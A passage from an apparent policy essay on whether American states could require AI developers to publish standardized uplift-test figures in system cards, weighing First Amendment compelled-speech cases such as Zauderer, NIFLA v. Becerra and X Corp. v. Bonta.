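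A split of seven to two among experts whom the developer chose is weak evidence, and no rule on wording can make it stronger. The experts may share a blind spot. A confidence interval describes uncertainty from chance, and there is no equivalent for a shared mistake. A law that made claims based on judgement easier to publish than claims based on trials would also encourage developers to skip the trials. Starting the statement with "Uplift not measured" is meant to reduce that temptation but might not be enough.

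### Can an American state require these words?

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak as well as its power to silence them. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court upheld a rule that lawyers who advertise "no fee unless you win" must mention that losing clients may still owe costs. Under that decision, a state can require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its services if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not unjustified or too burdensome.

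Later decisions show how narrow that permission can be. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that California probably could not force pregnancy centers opposed to abortion to post notices about state services that included abortion. The notices were not about the centers' own services, and abortion is a controversial subject. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court considered a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The court found that these reports were not commercial speech and that the law probably violated the First Amendment. It objected that the state was making companies describe their policies, and reveal their opinions on controversial subjects, in terms the state had chosen.

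A developer could argue that the draft statement does the same. A system card isn't an advertisement, and AI risk has become a political question. Some parts of the statement would withstand that argument better than others. "4 of 77 people succeeded" is a fact about a test of the company's own product, much closer to a lawyer's fees than to a definition of hate speech. But "meaningful" is an opinion, as is a company's account of what would have changed its mind.

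A state could reduce the risk by requiring only the facts and leaving the conclusion optional. A developer would have to meet the standard for "no meaningful uplift" only if it chose to make that claim. It could also add its own comments, including strong criticism of the margin. The rule would then look more like a condition on a product claim than a requirement to state an opinion.

Even that version might be struck down. In the 1999 food label case, the court told the FDA to consider disclaimers before banning weakly supported claims. By the same reasoning, a court might let a developer write "no meaningful uplift" regardless of the interval, as long as the required figures appeared beside it. This would still be better than the present situation, because readers could see when the claim didn't match the figures. A court could also decide that even requiring the figures compels speech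 on a controversial subject, and careful drafting can't rule that out.

A state could avoid part of the problem by buying AI services only from companies that publish the statement, although courts also limit the conditions governments can attach to contracts. Companies could also adopt the wording voluntarily, as many medical journals did with CONSORT. The First Amendment does not apply to European regulators, and if the EU asked for these figures in the public version of a model report, American readers could see them too.
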